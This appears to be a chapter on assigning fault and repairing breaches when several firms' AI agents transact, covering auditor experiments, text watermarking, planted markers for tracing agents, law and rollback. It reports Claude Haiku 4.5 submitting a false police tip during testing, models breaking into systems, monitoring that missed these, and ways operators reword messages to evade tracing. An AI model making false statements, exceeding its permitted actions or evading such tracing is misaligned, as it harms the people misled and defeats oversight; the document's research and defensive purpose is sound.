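Automated judges with this accuracy can still save an investigator a lot of time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends using them to rank the steps likely to be at fault, group similar incidents and find earlier cases, and accepts a tentative automatic label for minor failures. A human still decides any attribution that someone signs, and the record keeps that decision separate from the machine's proposal. Taking the majority answer from several models doesn't remove the need for a human decision, because the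 models may all make the same mistake.

A judge's closeness to the right step is less informative when traces are short. Influence graphs came within three steps of the labelled step in 84% of cases, but that range covers up to seven steps, and the runs in that part of Who&When average only nine. The same precision would be very useful in a trace of several hundred steps.

Formal rules can give the judge a better starting point. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes AgentRx, a system that turns tool definitions and company policies into constraints that a program can check. AgentRx records each violation with its evidence and uses this record to look for the first step from which the run could not recover. For the payment of 900, an auditor could start with the mechanical finding that e6 broke R2, have a model rank the earlier steps that e6 relied on, and use the reruns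 to test the most likely ones. If e5 ranked first and the payment agent no longer paid once the auditor corrected e5, the evidence would come from an experiment that the other firms could repeat rather than from the model's opinion.

The reruns still give no basis for choosing between e4 and e5, since correcting either would have prevented the breach. The firms have to make that choice themselves, preferably in the contract. If the contract holds each firm responsible for rules its own agents break, the buyer has no claim against the supplier for e4. The buyer may have a claim if the contract also makes a firm liable for false statements that another firm's agent relies on, provided the supplier's statement was false and not just unsigned.

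## Assigning fault when only reports or fragments survive

The investigation of the 900 payment assumed the auditor had one trace of all events. In practice, the supplier holds the records behind e4, the buyer holds e5 and e6, and the carrier has only its own correspondence. Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain, because nobody can join the firms' separate records. They recommend a shared way to verify each agent's principal, a shared tamper-evident log, and a signed record from each firm of what its agents did.

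Without such arrangements, firms mostly exchange reports. Nian and colleagues point out that an agent's output also loses its context when someone copies it into an email or a ticketing system. The auditor then lacks the full inputs that raised accuracy in Chen and colleagues' tests. Unlike an incomplete trace, a report may also contain its writer's opinion about who was at fault.

### An auditor that reads the agents' reports

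Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, tested how such opinions affect an auditor. The experiment simulates a supply chain with six steps: certifying the raw material, manufacture, quality inspection, freight, and intake at the distributor and at the shop. A run works as follows:

1. The program inserts one defect at one of the first five steps. Either a quantity contradicts earlier figures or a required record is missing. The sixth step never gets a defect, because no later agent could notice it.
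2. One agent handles each step and files a report. The report states whether the agent raises an alarm, what kind of problem it found and which step it suspects, followed by an explanation in free text.
3. Later agents receive the documents but not the earlier agents' reports. Separate servers control what each agent can see.
4. Another model, the auditor, names the step where the defect entered. It reads either the reports, together with the initial paperwork, or the full set of raw documents.

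All six agents ran on GPT-4.1 Mini in one set of runs and on Claude Haiku 4.5 in the other. The main auditor was a mid-sized Qwen model. Its accuracy depended heavily on whether any agent had named the true origin:

| Agents' model | Any agent named the true origin? | Runs | Auditor correct from reports | Auditor correct from documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No | 5,875 | 4.1% | 60.3% |
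| GPT-4.1 Mini | Yes | 4,003 | 70.5% | 76.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 2,414 | 8.7% | 69.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 6,468 | 80.6% | 69.1% |

The 4.1% is far below the 20% that random guessing among five steps would give, partly because the first row contains only runs in which none of the steps the agents suspected was the faulty one. Choosing one of the agents' suspects in these runs is always wrong, and the auditor chose one about 94% of the time. The GPT-4.1 Mini agents were also poor sources. When a record was missing, they blamed the first step in 95% of cases, wherever the defect had entered.

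The agents' opinions were still somewhat useful. When the Claude agents named the right step, the auditor did better with their reports than with the documents.

### Deleting one line

Reports and documents differ in many ways, so the table can't show that the opinions caused the errors. Arslan therefore deleted one line from the reports, "Suspected origin: step N", and left everything else unchanged. The same auditor then judged the same runs again. The changes below come from unrounded figures:

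| Agents' model | Agents' suggestion | Correct with the line | Correct without it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Wrong | 4.1% | 45.2% | +41.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Right | 70.5% | 55.7% | −14.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Wrong | 8.7% | 35.4% | +26.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Right | 80.6% | 71.6% | −9.0 |

The first two versions of the test ran two days apart, so a change in the auditor's model could have explained the difference. Arslan repeated the comparison with both kinds of report mixed in one session and got gains of 41.3 and 29.0 points where the agents were wrong. The difference could also have arisen because the free text revealed the answer in some runs. Excluding those runs did not change the gain for GPT-4.1 Mini but reduced the gain for Claude from 26.7 to 20.1 points.

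The deleted line therefore caused much, but not all, of the damage. In the GPT-4.1 Mini runs where the agents were wrong, the auditor still did worse with the shortened reports (45.2%) than with the documents (60.3%).

### When deleting the line helps

Whether a firm should delete the line depends on how often its agents are wrong. If *p* is the share of runs with a wrong suggestion, the GPT-4.1 Mini figures give

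net change = 41.2*p* − 14.7(1 − *p*)

This is zero when

*p* = 14.7 / (41.2 + 14.7) ≈ 0.26

So deletion helps if the agents are wrong more than about 26% of the time. The GPT-4.1 Mini agents were wrong in about 60% of these runs, so deletion gives a net gain of about 18.6 points. For Claude Haiku, the break-even point is 9.0 / (26.7 + 9.0), or about 25%, and the agents were wrong in 27% of runs. The gain is only 0.7 points, so deleting the line makes almost no difference.

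Arslan also reports that overall accuracy rose from 26.0% to 35.5% with GPT-4.1 Mini agents and from 63.2% to 63.5% with Claude agents. The first increase is smaller than 18.6 points, so the overall figures seem to include runs outside the two groups, perhaps those in which no agent suspected anything.

The 26% break-even point is a rough estimate. The 95% confidence intervals are 35.3 to 46.9 points for the gain and 4.9 to 25.5 points for the loss. Combining their extremes gives a break-even point between about 9% and 42%. A firm can estimate its own *p* by giving its agents test cases with known faults, but the estimate will be misleading if real disputes are harder than the tests.

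### Other auditors and another industry

A stronger auditor doesn't reliably solve the problem. Arslan repeated the test with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as auditors, using about 200 runs for each combination. In runs where the agents were wrong, deleting the line improved accuracy by 8.5 to 39.0 points. With the line in place, GPT-5 found the true origin in only 5.0% of these GPT-4.1 Mini runs. The highest accuracy with the line in place was 46.0%, by Sonnet 5 on the Claude Haiku runs, and it rose to 76.5% when the line was deleted.

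The loss in cases where the agents were right varied more. With GPT-4.1 Mini's reports, the loss was 30.0 points for one auditor and 17.5 for the other, which moves the break-even point to somewhere between 31% and 56%. With Claude Haiku's reports, the loss was too small to distinguish from zero.

Arslan also simulated a software delivery process in which six vendors handle steps such as building, testing and security scanning. Deleting the line improved results by 47.7 and 61.1 points where the agents were wrong and did no measurable harm where they were right. The auditor could find the origin unaided from the remaining evidence there. Firms therefore shouldn't write 26% into a contract as a general threshold.

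Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, found a similar weakness in newer models on a different task. Each judge had to notice that an answer cited an internet standard after another had replaced it. The judges saw summaries of both standards, and in some runs also a record that wrongly listed the old one as still in force. Out of 24 such errors, they caught:

| Judge | Summaries only | Summaries and faulty record |
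|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |

Warning these three judges that the record might be incomplete restored most of the detections they had lost, but it also brought back false alarms. Shah and colleagues cite other research in which telling judges to ignore an earlier score didn't remove its influence. Withholding a doubtful conclusion from the auditor is therefore safer than showing it with an instruction to disregard it.

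Arslan's evidence is limited because both industries are simulations and the agents ran on small models that newer ones have since replaced. The main deletion test was also not in Arslan's preregistered plan, although the repeats with stronger auditors and in software delivery each followed a plan fixed before the data came in.

The agents also had no reason to lie, so the experiment doesn't cover a supplier that stands to lose 900 and instructs its agent to blame the buyer. When each step belonged to a different company, GPT-4.1 Mini agents named the right step in 6.1% of cases if the fault was their own company's and in 37.2% if it was another's. Ownership doesn't explain the difference, because accuracy varied with the position of the fault in the same way when one company owned all six steps.

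### False alarms and shared responsibility

An auditor that follows reports also passes on false accusations. Arslan gave the Qwen auditor defect-free runs and told it that there might be nothing to find. When an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34.4% of the GPT-4.1 Mini runs and 62.6% of the Claude Haiku runs. When every agent had stayed silent, it did not blame anyone in any of the 7,996 runs.

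Arslan concludes that the auditor relays accusations more than it checks them. The false alarms support this well, but the silent runs support it less because blaming nobody was the right answer in those runs. A better test would use defective runs in which no agent had noticed the problem.

The wording of the auditor's task can also affect accuracy. The main experiment's instructions stated that there was a defect. With neutral instructions, accuracy on defective GPT-4.1 Mini runs rose from 26.0% to 38.2%, though it didn't change for Claude. The buyer should therefore ask "Did anything go wrong, and if so where?" rather than "Which step caused the breach?"

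The experiment originally tested whether agents raise fewer alarms when they share responsibility. Some agents were told that each was personally responsible for reporting problems, and others that all were responsible together. Arslan expected the difference between these groups to grow as the six steps were divided among more companies (one, three or six), but found no clear increase. The estimated effects were +1.1 points for GPT-4.1 Mini and −1.3 for Claude Haiku, and both confidence intervals included zero.

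Arslan's results are compatible with Srinivasan and colleagues' finding that agents in teams check less than single agents, because Arslan always used six agents and varied only their instructions and the number of companies. In an unplanned analysis, agents with personal responsibility were somewhat better at telling defective runs from clean ones, by 3.8 and 5.9 points, regardless of the number of companies. For GPT-4.1 Mini, this advantage came mostly from one especially emphatic version of the instructions.

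### Recovering authorship from the text alone

Sometimes even the reports are gone. Suppose all that remains is a delivery summary that several agents wrote together, without their names. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, describe implicit execution tracing, which hides a statistical mark in each agent's choice of words. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a score. The method works as follows:

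1. Each agent has its own key. Together with the preceding token, the key determines which scores go up slightly and which go down.
2. The agent chooses its next token using the altered scores. One word reveals nothing, but a longer passage contains more of the favoured tokens than chance would produce.
3. The auditor has a registry of all the keys. It measures how well each stretch of text fits each key, looks for points where the best-fitting key changes, and assigns each segment to an agent.

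The auditor needs long passages because chance affects the average score less as the number of tokens grows. In a simplified calculation, each favoured token counts as +1 and each disfavoured one as −1. Under the wrong key, the average over *n* tokens should be about 0, with a typical random deviation of 1/√*n*. If the average under the right key is 0.4, it is 1.6 times that deviation over 16 tokens and 3.2 times over 64. But a very long passage may include text by several agents. In the tests, 64 tokens worked better than 16 or 256.

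The method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent in groups of four to six when the text was intact. Language models that tried to identify the authors by reading the text got at most 32% right. Two older marking methods reached 74% to 84%, so much of the advantage comes from having any mark at all. Marking did not significantly change how well a small model solved arithmetic and school maths problems, although each test had only 100 problems.

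Nian, Cao and colleagues then used the recovered authorship to look for the agent at fault in Who&When failures. This is a harder question than who wrote a passage:

| Transcript | Correct agent at fault |
|---|---|
| Marked text, names present | 33.1% to 54.2% |
| Marked text, names removed | 21.5% to 24.5% |
| Unmarked text, names removed | 0% to 4.2% |

Accuracy in the last row is almost bound to be low, because a judge can hardly name an agent when the transcript contains no names. Comparing the first two rows is fairer, and shows that the mark preserved about half of the original accuracy. That is enough to suggest whom to ask first, but far too little to decide who is liable.

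The firms would also need to trust whoever keeps the registry. The key that detects a mark also produces it, so the keeper could create text that appears to be from any of their agents. A digital signature avoids this because checking it requires only the public key. The method assumes that every agent applies its mark honestly, and it doesn't address forgery or deliberate removal. Translating the text into Chinese and back reduced token accuracy by about 5%, and heavier rewriting reduces it more.

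Marks in text are least useful for the actions that matter most in the three-firm order. A payment consists of a tool name, a payee and an amount, which leaves no room for a choice of words. *TRACE* (2026) explains that text marks are largely lost when software turns an agent's decisions into such records. Some newer methods therefore put the mark in the agent's choice of actions. But if only one action makes sense, pushing the agent towards another harms the task. Recovering these marks reliably as an agent's circumstances change is still an open question, according to *Is This Your Agent?* (2026).

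Knowing who wrote an entry also leaves most of the audit undone. A mark could show that the buyer's agent wrote "inspection result: passed" at e5, but not where the result came from or whether R2 allowed the payment. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues therefore treat recovery from text as a last resort, not a substitute for logging.

### What to require in a report

If the firms expect to settle disputes from reports, they should agree on a format beforehand. Arslan recommends separate fields for observations and conclusions, so that the firms can withhold the conclusions from the auditor. For e5, the buyer's report might contain:

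| Field | Entry | When the auditor sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The supplier's agent wrote that the goods had passed. No signed inspection record came with the message. | Immediately |
| Sources | Where to find the original message, and its hash | Immediately |
| Conclusion | Suspected origin: supplier's agent | After recording a first finding |

Showing the auditor the agents' conclusion later is a possible compromise between keeping and deleting it. The auditor would first reach its own finding, then read the agents' suspicions and explain any disagreement to a person. This would preserve the value of a correct suggestion, but nobody has tested whether the auditor would just change its finding to match the agents' suspicions. The observation field also has to be free of opinions, because removing a single field doesn't remove all of an agent's opinions. In the Claude Haiku runs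 where the agents' suggestions were wrong, nearly a third had free text that named the true step or the company responsible for it.

Access to the source documents matters more than the format. The auditor found the origin in 63.9% of GPT-4.1 Mini runs and 63.3% of Claude Haiku runs when it worked from the documents, so its accuracy hardly depended on which agents had filed the reports. When it worked from the reports instead, it found the origin in 26.0% of GPT-4.1 Mini runs and 63.2% of Claude Haiku runs. The contract should therefore let the auditor obtain the source documents from each firm.

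Even with the documents, the auditor was wrong in more than a third of runs, so a person should still make the final decision.

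## Tracing an agent to the person or company that answers for it

The three firms know which agent belongs to which firm, because each agent can present a delegation token. But suppose an unknown agent poses as the carrier's, asks for a surcharge of 15 to be paid into a new bank account, and the buyer's agent pays. R1 allows this, because the total is only 995. The buyer's log shows what the other agent wrote and when. It may be obvious that an AI wrote the messages, but the buyer still doesn't know whom to ask for its money back.

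Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, explain that the evidence needed to trace an agent to its owner is split between the victim and the model vendor. Many capable agents run on a model hosted by a vendor such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The victim sees what the agent does but not which account is behind it. The vendor can link every model call to an account, but it doesn't see what the agent does elsewhere and can't easily identify the right session. In 2026, an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in one of its tests. It became clear whose agent it was only when the two investigations connected.

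Investigators can already bridge this gap with platform records, payment trails and court orders, but they have to start afresh for every incident.

### Planting a marker for the vendor to find

Chocron and colleagues propose a quicker route, which starts when a victim reports an incident to an authority. The authority could be the police, a platform's abuse team or another accountable organisation that vendors recognise.

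1. The authority puts a distinctive marker into something the agent will read, and notes the time.
2. It sends the marker and a narrow time window to each participating vendor.
3. Each vendor searches the model inputs from that window and ranks the sessions that match.
4. The vendor reviews the matches. It can then warn or suspend the account holder, or pass the result to the authority for legal proceedings.

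The simplest marker is a code. The authority could answer the false carrier with "Please quote reference RMA-7T4Q19". If the agent passes this message to a hosted model, the code appears in the vendor's records next to the account.

The authority needs a way to reach the agent. If the agent contacts others but never accepts incoming contact, the authority has to predict where the agent will go next and plant the marker there. A wrong prediction produces no evidence, but it doesn't incriminate anyone else.

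An operator who wants to stay hidden can have a program reword every message before the model receives it, which destroys the code. The authority then uses markers that survive rewording, such as an angry tone or a particular topic. Each marker is common, so the authority secretly picks several from a longer list, and the vendor looks for sessions that contain most of the chosen markers.

### Accuracy and false matches

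Chocron and colleagues tested the method on 200,000 generated conversations, on real web pages, and on an agent attempting fifteen hacking exercises. They marked 10,000 of the web pages and left about 200,000 others unmarked. They used the unmarked material to measure how often the search would match an innocent session.

The search found every code planted in a conversation or in the hacking exercises, as long as the code reached the model. When a program cleans up the page first, a code's placement affects whether it gets through. One such filter, which removed tracking codes, let through 90% of the codes in filenames but only 24% of those in page metadata.

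Markers based on meaning gave these results when the authority planted five of them:

| Material | Markers required for a match | Found, no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after rewriting aimed at the markers | Unmarked sessions matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking sessions | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

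The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the markers look easier to detect than they are.

The fifth column assumes that the operator knows the full list of possible markers but not which ones the authority chose. In conversations, such an operator would usually escape detection. Planting nine markers raised the share found after targeted rewriting to 84.7%. The rewriting removed 28% of the names and similar details and 27% of the numbers, which a scam agent would often need. An operator could instead discard every conversation with enough of the listed properties to risk a match, but in one test this threw away 84% of the unmarked conversations.

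Even a low false-match rate produces many false matches when many conversations are active. If 10,000 innocent conversations fall in the time window, a rate of 1.5% produces about 150. A stricter rule, requiring six of nine markers, lowers the rate to 0.20%, or about 20 false matches, but finds the right conversation only 79% of the time. A second exchange with new markers would shorten the list of matches, although conversations that matched by chance once may be more likely to do so again. A vendor can therefore use a match on meaning to decide which accounts to examine, but the match is too weak to justify suspending one.

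### Privacy, and the alternative of registration

The vendor runs the search itself, so the authority never sees unrelated conversations. The vendor accepts requests only from authorised parties with a legitimate reason, limits the number of requests and records them for audit. Chocron and colleagues also want someone to review each match before the vendor acts. These safeguards depend on the vendor's honesty and its judgement of what counts as a legitimate reason, since the account holder doesn't learn of the request.

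The method can't trace an agent whose operator runs the model on its own computers, because no vendor has a record of the calls. It covers open models that a hosting company runs for its customers. If the account belongs to a software firm that runs agents for hundreds of clients, the investigator would also need that firm's records.

Registering every agent in advance would avoid some of these problems. A counterparty could check who is responsible before agreeing to anything, false matches would be rare, and it wouldn't matter where the model runs. But dishonest operators could avoid registering, and honest ones would have to reveal who they are even when nothing has gone wrong. Chocron and colleagues consider it an advantage of their protocol that it doesn't require universal registration. The three firms can insist on identification because they can refuse to deal with an agent that has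 none, but a police website that accepts anonymous tips can't, so the two approaches suit different situations.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it make up tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form, claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), which quotes the company's report, the model's instructions prohibited purchases, logins, personal data and "anything destructive", but not submitting forms. A monitor with a rule against submitting forms on outside sites would have stopped the model.

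Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Two days later, it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers several kinds of unintended action and describes their real-world impact as minimal.

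Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the police had not known about the tip and then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" and said technology companies must prevent their systems from giving false information to law enforcement.

News accounts don't explain the 72 days, or the nine days between the discovery and the call to the police. The spam filter probably contributed, because nobody outside Anthropic had a reason to complain. Anthropic's monitoring also seems to have been inadequate, since the company cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that monitoring would catch such behaviour.

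The amount of material also makes searching difficult. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a separate investigation into break-ins by its models. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one incident. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged.

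If the police had suspected an AI, they could have given Anthropic the text of the page and the time of the tip. This might have been enough to find the session without planting anything, because a marker can be any long passage that is unlikely to appear in another session at the same moment. But the protocol starts with a victim who knows that something happened, and in this case only the operator could have noticed.

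### Whose act it is in law

Once the owner is known, a court still has to decide whether the agent's act counts as the owner's. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, or UNCITRAL, has written a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN General Assembly backed in a resolution of 4 December 2024. It has no legal force until a country enacts it, but firms can write the same rules into their contracts. Article 7 contains the main ones:

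- The parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for deciding whose act it was.
- Without such a procedure, the act belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
- An unexpected outcome is not enough to avoid this.

According to UNCITRAL's guide, attribution identifies the person behind the output but doesn't determine who is liable. A firm also keeps any claim it has against the company that supplied its agent.

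Article 8, which countries can choose to include, protects a firm from some of its agent's mistakes. Suppose the supplier's agent offers the 90 units at 0.10 each instead of 10, so the order costs 9 instead of 900. The offer is still the supplier's act, but the buyer can't rely on it if the supplier could not reasonably have expected it and the buyer knew, or should have known, that the supplier didn't expect it.

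California has a narrower rule already in force. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records that the bill became law on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI can't argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant isn't automatically liable, though, and may still present evidence that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

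### Dividing fault along a chain

The remaining arguments about fault are hardest to settle when several companies' agents work together. Anita Srinivasan, in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, considers an agent that passes a task to a second company's agent, which calls a third. Nobody chose this combination in advance, and three established legal approaches fit it poorly:

- Product liability treats a product as an assembly of known parts, but here an agent picks the parts while it works.
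- An employer answers for an employee whose actions it authorised, but the first company may not know that the third company's agent was involved.
- Courts can divide a loss among several wrongdoers, but they need evidence of what each one contributed, and few systems record what passed between the agents.

Srinivasan also objects that AB 316 doesn't specify which of the three companies loses the defence. This seems mistaken, because the wording covers anyone who developed, modified or used the AI alleged to have caused the harm. But the law lacks a way to divide the loss between the companies. Srinivasan proposes mandatory records of every handover, verifiable identities for agents, and a rule for sharing liability. One option is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it can show otherwise. That would give victims an obvious company to sue, but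 it could be unfair to a developer whose agent passed on a false statement it couldn't check.

### Who bears the 900

Suppose the supplier's unsigned claim of an inspection (e4) was false. Under Article 7, the claim is the supplier's act, relaying it (e5) and paying the 900 (e6) are the buyer's acts, and the carrier isn't involved. The supplier can't disown the claim by saying that its agent made it up, and the buyer can't disown the payment by saying that its agent misdescribed a message.

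This doesn't yet decide who bears the 900, or even whether anyone has lost it. If the contract contains no special rule, much depends on the goods:

| What the buyer finds | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| All 90 units are sound | Nobody. The buyer owed the 900 anyway and only paid too early. |
| The units are worthless and the supplier can pay | The supplier, under the ordinary law on defective goods |
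| The units are worthless and the supplier is insolvent | The buyer, because it paid without the protection of R2 |

In the second case, the buyer may not need to prove anything about e4. If the buyer bases its claim on the false statement, the supplier will reply that R2 required a signed record and that the buyer should not have relied on an unsigned message. Article 8 would probably not help the supplier, because the missing signature should have warned the buyer that the statement was unverified, but not that the supplier hadn't expected its agent to make it.

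Some courts might divide the loss, though whether they can depends on the country and the type of claim. To use made-up shares, if a court put 60% of the fault on the supplier and 40% on the buyer, the supplier would pay 540 and the buyer would bear 360. Where AB 316 applies, the supplier could point to the buyer's carelessness at e5 but couldn't argue that its own agent had acted autonomously.

The firms can avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing on the answer beforehand. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard terms for automated contracts between businesses, which the European Law Institute has not yet approved. If a contract makes each firm answer both for the rules its agents break and for their false statements, it also has to specify which clause takes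 precedence when both apply, as they do here, where the buyer's agents broke R2 and the supplier's agent made the false statement.

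## Repairing a violation and changing the agreement

Deciding who bears the 900 doesn't get the money back or the goods inspected. The payment at e6 broke R2, and the firms still have to repair the breach. They should consider their options in this order:

1. **Undo the action.** If the bank has queued the payment but not sent it, the buyer can cancel it, and no money moves.
2. **Compensate for it.** If the supplier already has the money, a refund offsets the payment, though both transfers remain in the bank's records.
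3. **Limit further harm.** If the supplier has spent the 900 and is insolvent, the buyer can at least stop its agents from paying this supplier again.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own context from the outside world. Software can always roll back the context by deleting its latest entries, but it can restore the outside world only partly. For example, deleting e5 from the context of the buyer's agent would leave the 900 in the supplier's account.

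Some actions have no compensation. If an agent has emailed the confidential price file to a stranger, the buyer can change its prices, but the stranger will still know the old ones. *Atomix* (2026) therefore holds back emails, payments and deletions until the whole job is certain to go ahead. In a test that aborted jobs for five reasons, a system that relied on compensation still sent an email in four of the five cases, while Atomix sent none. Holding an action back requires knowing beforehand that it is irreversible. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes declaring whether each tool call is reversible, so that a deterministic program can classify the call before it runs.

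### Sagas and the evidence on rollback

In 1987 Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga, a way to recover when a long database job fails halfway. *POLAR* (2026) describes how recent systems adapt it to language-model agents. A saga divides the job into steps and pairs each step with an action that compensates for it:

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | Order 90 units | Cancel the order |
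| e2 | Book the carrier | Cancel the booking |
| e6 | Pay 900 | Refund 900 |

If the deal collapses, the firms carry out the steps in the right-hand column from the bottom up, because later steps depend on earlier ones. Cancelling the order first could leave a truck on its way to collect goods that are no longer for sale. Reversing the steps doesn't always restore the original state exactly, since the carrier may charge a cancellation fee.

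In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) test whether agents can do this reliably. RAC logs every tool call. When a call fails, it retries the call, then looks for an alternative, and finally runs the compensating actions in reverse order. An ordinary program controls the rollback, although a language model may have to work out which action compensates for which.

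The hardest test asks an agent to book flights for three people, with the booking system rigged to fail on the third. The agent then has to cancel the first two. The table shows how many of three attempts succeeded:

| Method | With Gemini 2.5 Flash | With GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0 | 0 |
| Agent with instructions on recovery | 0 | 0 |
| SagaLLM, which plans the job and its compensations in advance | 1 | 0 |
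| RAC | 2 | 0 |

Three attempts are too few to rank the methods, but it is discouraging that the stronger model didn't improve the results in the last column. Perera and colleagues suspect hallucination. They also had to modify SagaLLM's published code to make it run, so its results may not reflect how the original performs. RAC did better when machines in a scheduling task broke down permanently, succeeding in all three attempts with each model.

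RAC also assumes that a tool has no side effects if RAC can't find a compensating action for it. If the buyer's payment tool had no matching refund tool, a rollback would skip the 900 payment. A safer system would stop there and alert a person.

A compensating action also needs permission. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) extends the permission for an action to its compensation if the condition for the action later becomes false. *Agent libOS* (2026) would instead authorise each compensation separately. Separate authorisation fits the three firms better, because the refund comes out of the supplier's account and the buyer's policy has no authority over that account.

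### Duties that begin with a breach

R2 forbids the buyer to pay without a signed record but doesn't specify what should happen if the buyer pays anyway. A secondary duty is one that arises because someone broke an earlier duty. Contracts contain many of these, such as the duty to pay interest on a late payment, but secondary duties are hard to express in logic.

Logics of duty commonly define a duty as something that is true in every acceptable situation. Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, use a definition of this kind. Now take four plausible statements about the 900:

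1. The buyer must not pay early.
2. It must be the case that if the buyer doesn't pay early, it doesn't reclaim the money.
3. If the buyer does pay early, it must reclaim the money.
4. The buyer has paid early.

In every acceptable situation the buyer doesn't pay early (1), so it doesn't reclaim the money either (2). The buyer therefore has a duty not to reclaim the money. But 3 and 4 imply that it has a duty to reclaim the money. This contradiction is a version of Chisholm's paradox, a puzzle in the logic of duties. Rewriting 3 as "in every acceptable situation, an early payment leads to a reclaim" removes the contradiction but makes 3 trivially true. No acceptable situation contains an early payment, so "an early payment leads to a second early payment" would be just as true.

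One way out is to let duties change over time. Before e6 the buyer's duty is not to pay early. After e6, only situations in which the payment has already happened are still possible, and the duty has to pick the best of those. Kalala and colleagues model actions that create duties. In their example, unlocking a door creates a duty to lock it again, which continues until something explicitly ends it. Treated the same way, e6 would create a duty to repair:

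```
Breach(p)    :- PayForGoods(p, g), not InspectedBefore(p, g).
Repaired(p)  :- Refunded(p).
Repaired(p)  :- PayForGoods(p, g), PassedInspectionAfter(p, g).
RepairDue(p) :- Breach(p), not Repaired(p).
```

Because the rules include the words "Before" and "After", a later inspection ends the duty to repair, but the breach stays on record. If the first rule required only that an inspection record exist, a record signed a week later would make the breach disappear from the audit.

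The rules still don't cover partial refunds, set a deadline or specify who has to act. If the supplier refuses to return the money, another duty has to apply, and the contract needs a final step, such as referral to a court or an arbitrator, so that unmet duties don't keep leading to new ones indefinitely.

### Repairing the payment of 900

With these duties in the contract, the repair of e6 could run as follows:

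1. **Contain.** The buyer blocks further payments to the supplier and starts enforcing R2 in its monitor.
2. **Check.** The buyer asks the bank, not its payment agent, whether the 900 has left the account. If the payment is still in the queue, the buyer cancels it, and the repair is complete.
3. **Hold.** Otherwise the supplier moves the 900 into escrow.
4. **Inspect.** The inspector examines the 90 units and signs a record.
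5. **Settle.** If the goods pass, the supplier gets the 900. If they fail, the buyer gets it back and cancels the order.

Step 3 depends on the supplier's cooperation, so the contract should require that cooperation in advance. The firms might reasonably skip this step if the inspector can come the same day and the supplier is solvent.

A lost reply can cause trouble at any step. If the supplier's agent hears nothing after sending the 900 to escrow, it may send the payment again. Giving the transfer a fixed identifier lets the escrow service ignore the duplicate. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) injected ten kinds of fault into agents' tool calls and found no duplicates in selected tests of systems that used such identifiers. But without a step that compared the agent's records with the outside system, it was often unclear whether an action had happened. The full set of safeguards cut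 the rate of completed operations to about a seventh. That hardly matters for one refund but would matter for thousands of small ones.

The repair also affects R1. The buyer's total should stay at 980 until the bank confirms the refund, and then fall to 80 for the carriage. A buyer that deducted the 900 as soon as the supplier promised it, then ordered replacement goods for 900, would be committed to 1,880 if the refund never came. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) likewise keeps uncertain spending charged to the budget during recovery.

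### Amending the agreement without losing a duty

Sometimes the sensible repair is to change the agreement. Suppose a road closure makes delivery by 1 June impossible and the carrier proposes 3 June. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents*, describe a procedure for such changes:

1. A program looks up every outstanding duty in a shared ledger. This includes duties that aren't due yet, such as paying after acceptance.
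2. The proposed amendment has to settle each of these duties. It can carry the duty over unchanged, record it as performed, excuse it under an agreed exception, record it as breached, or release it with the consent of someone authorised to give it.
3. The program works out which firms have to consent. The agent that drafted the amendment can't shorten either list.
4. Each firm confirms a hash that covers both the new terms and the treatment of the old duties. Any later change to the text invalidates the confirmations. Silence never counts as consent, and neither does "we could do that if you pay the freight".
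5. When every confirmation is in, the new version replaces the old one in a single step. Until then the old version stays in force.

A later version of the software handles a change to a duty's content by replacing the duty with a new one and crediting work already done. For example, if 20 of 70 units have arrived, 50 remain.

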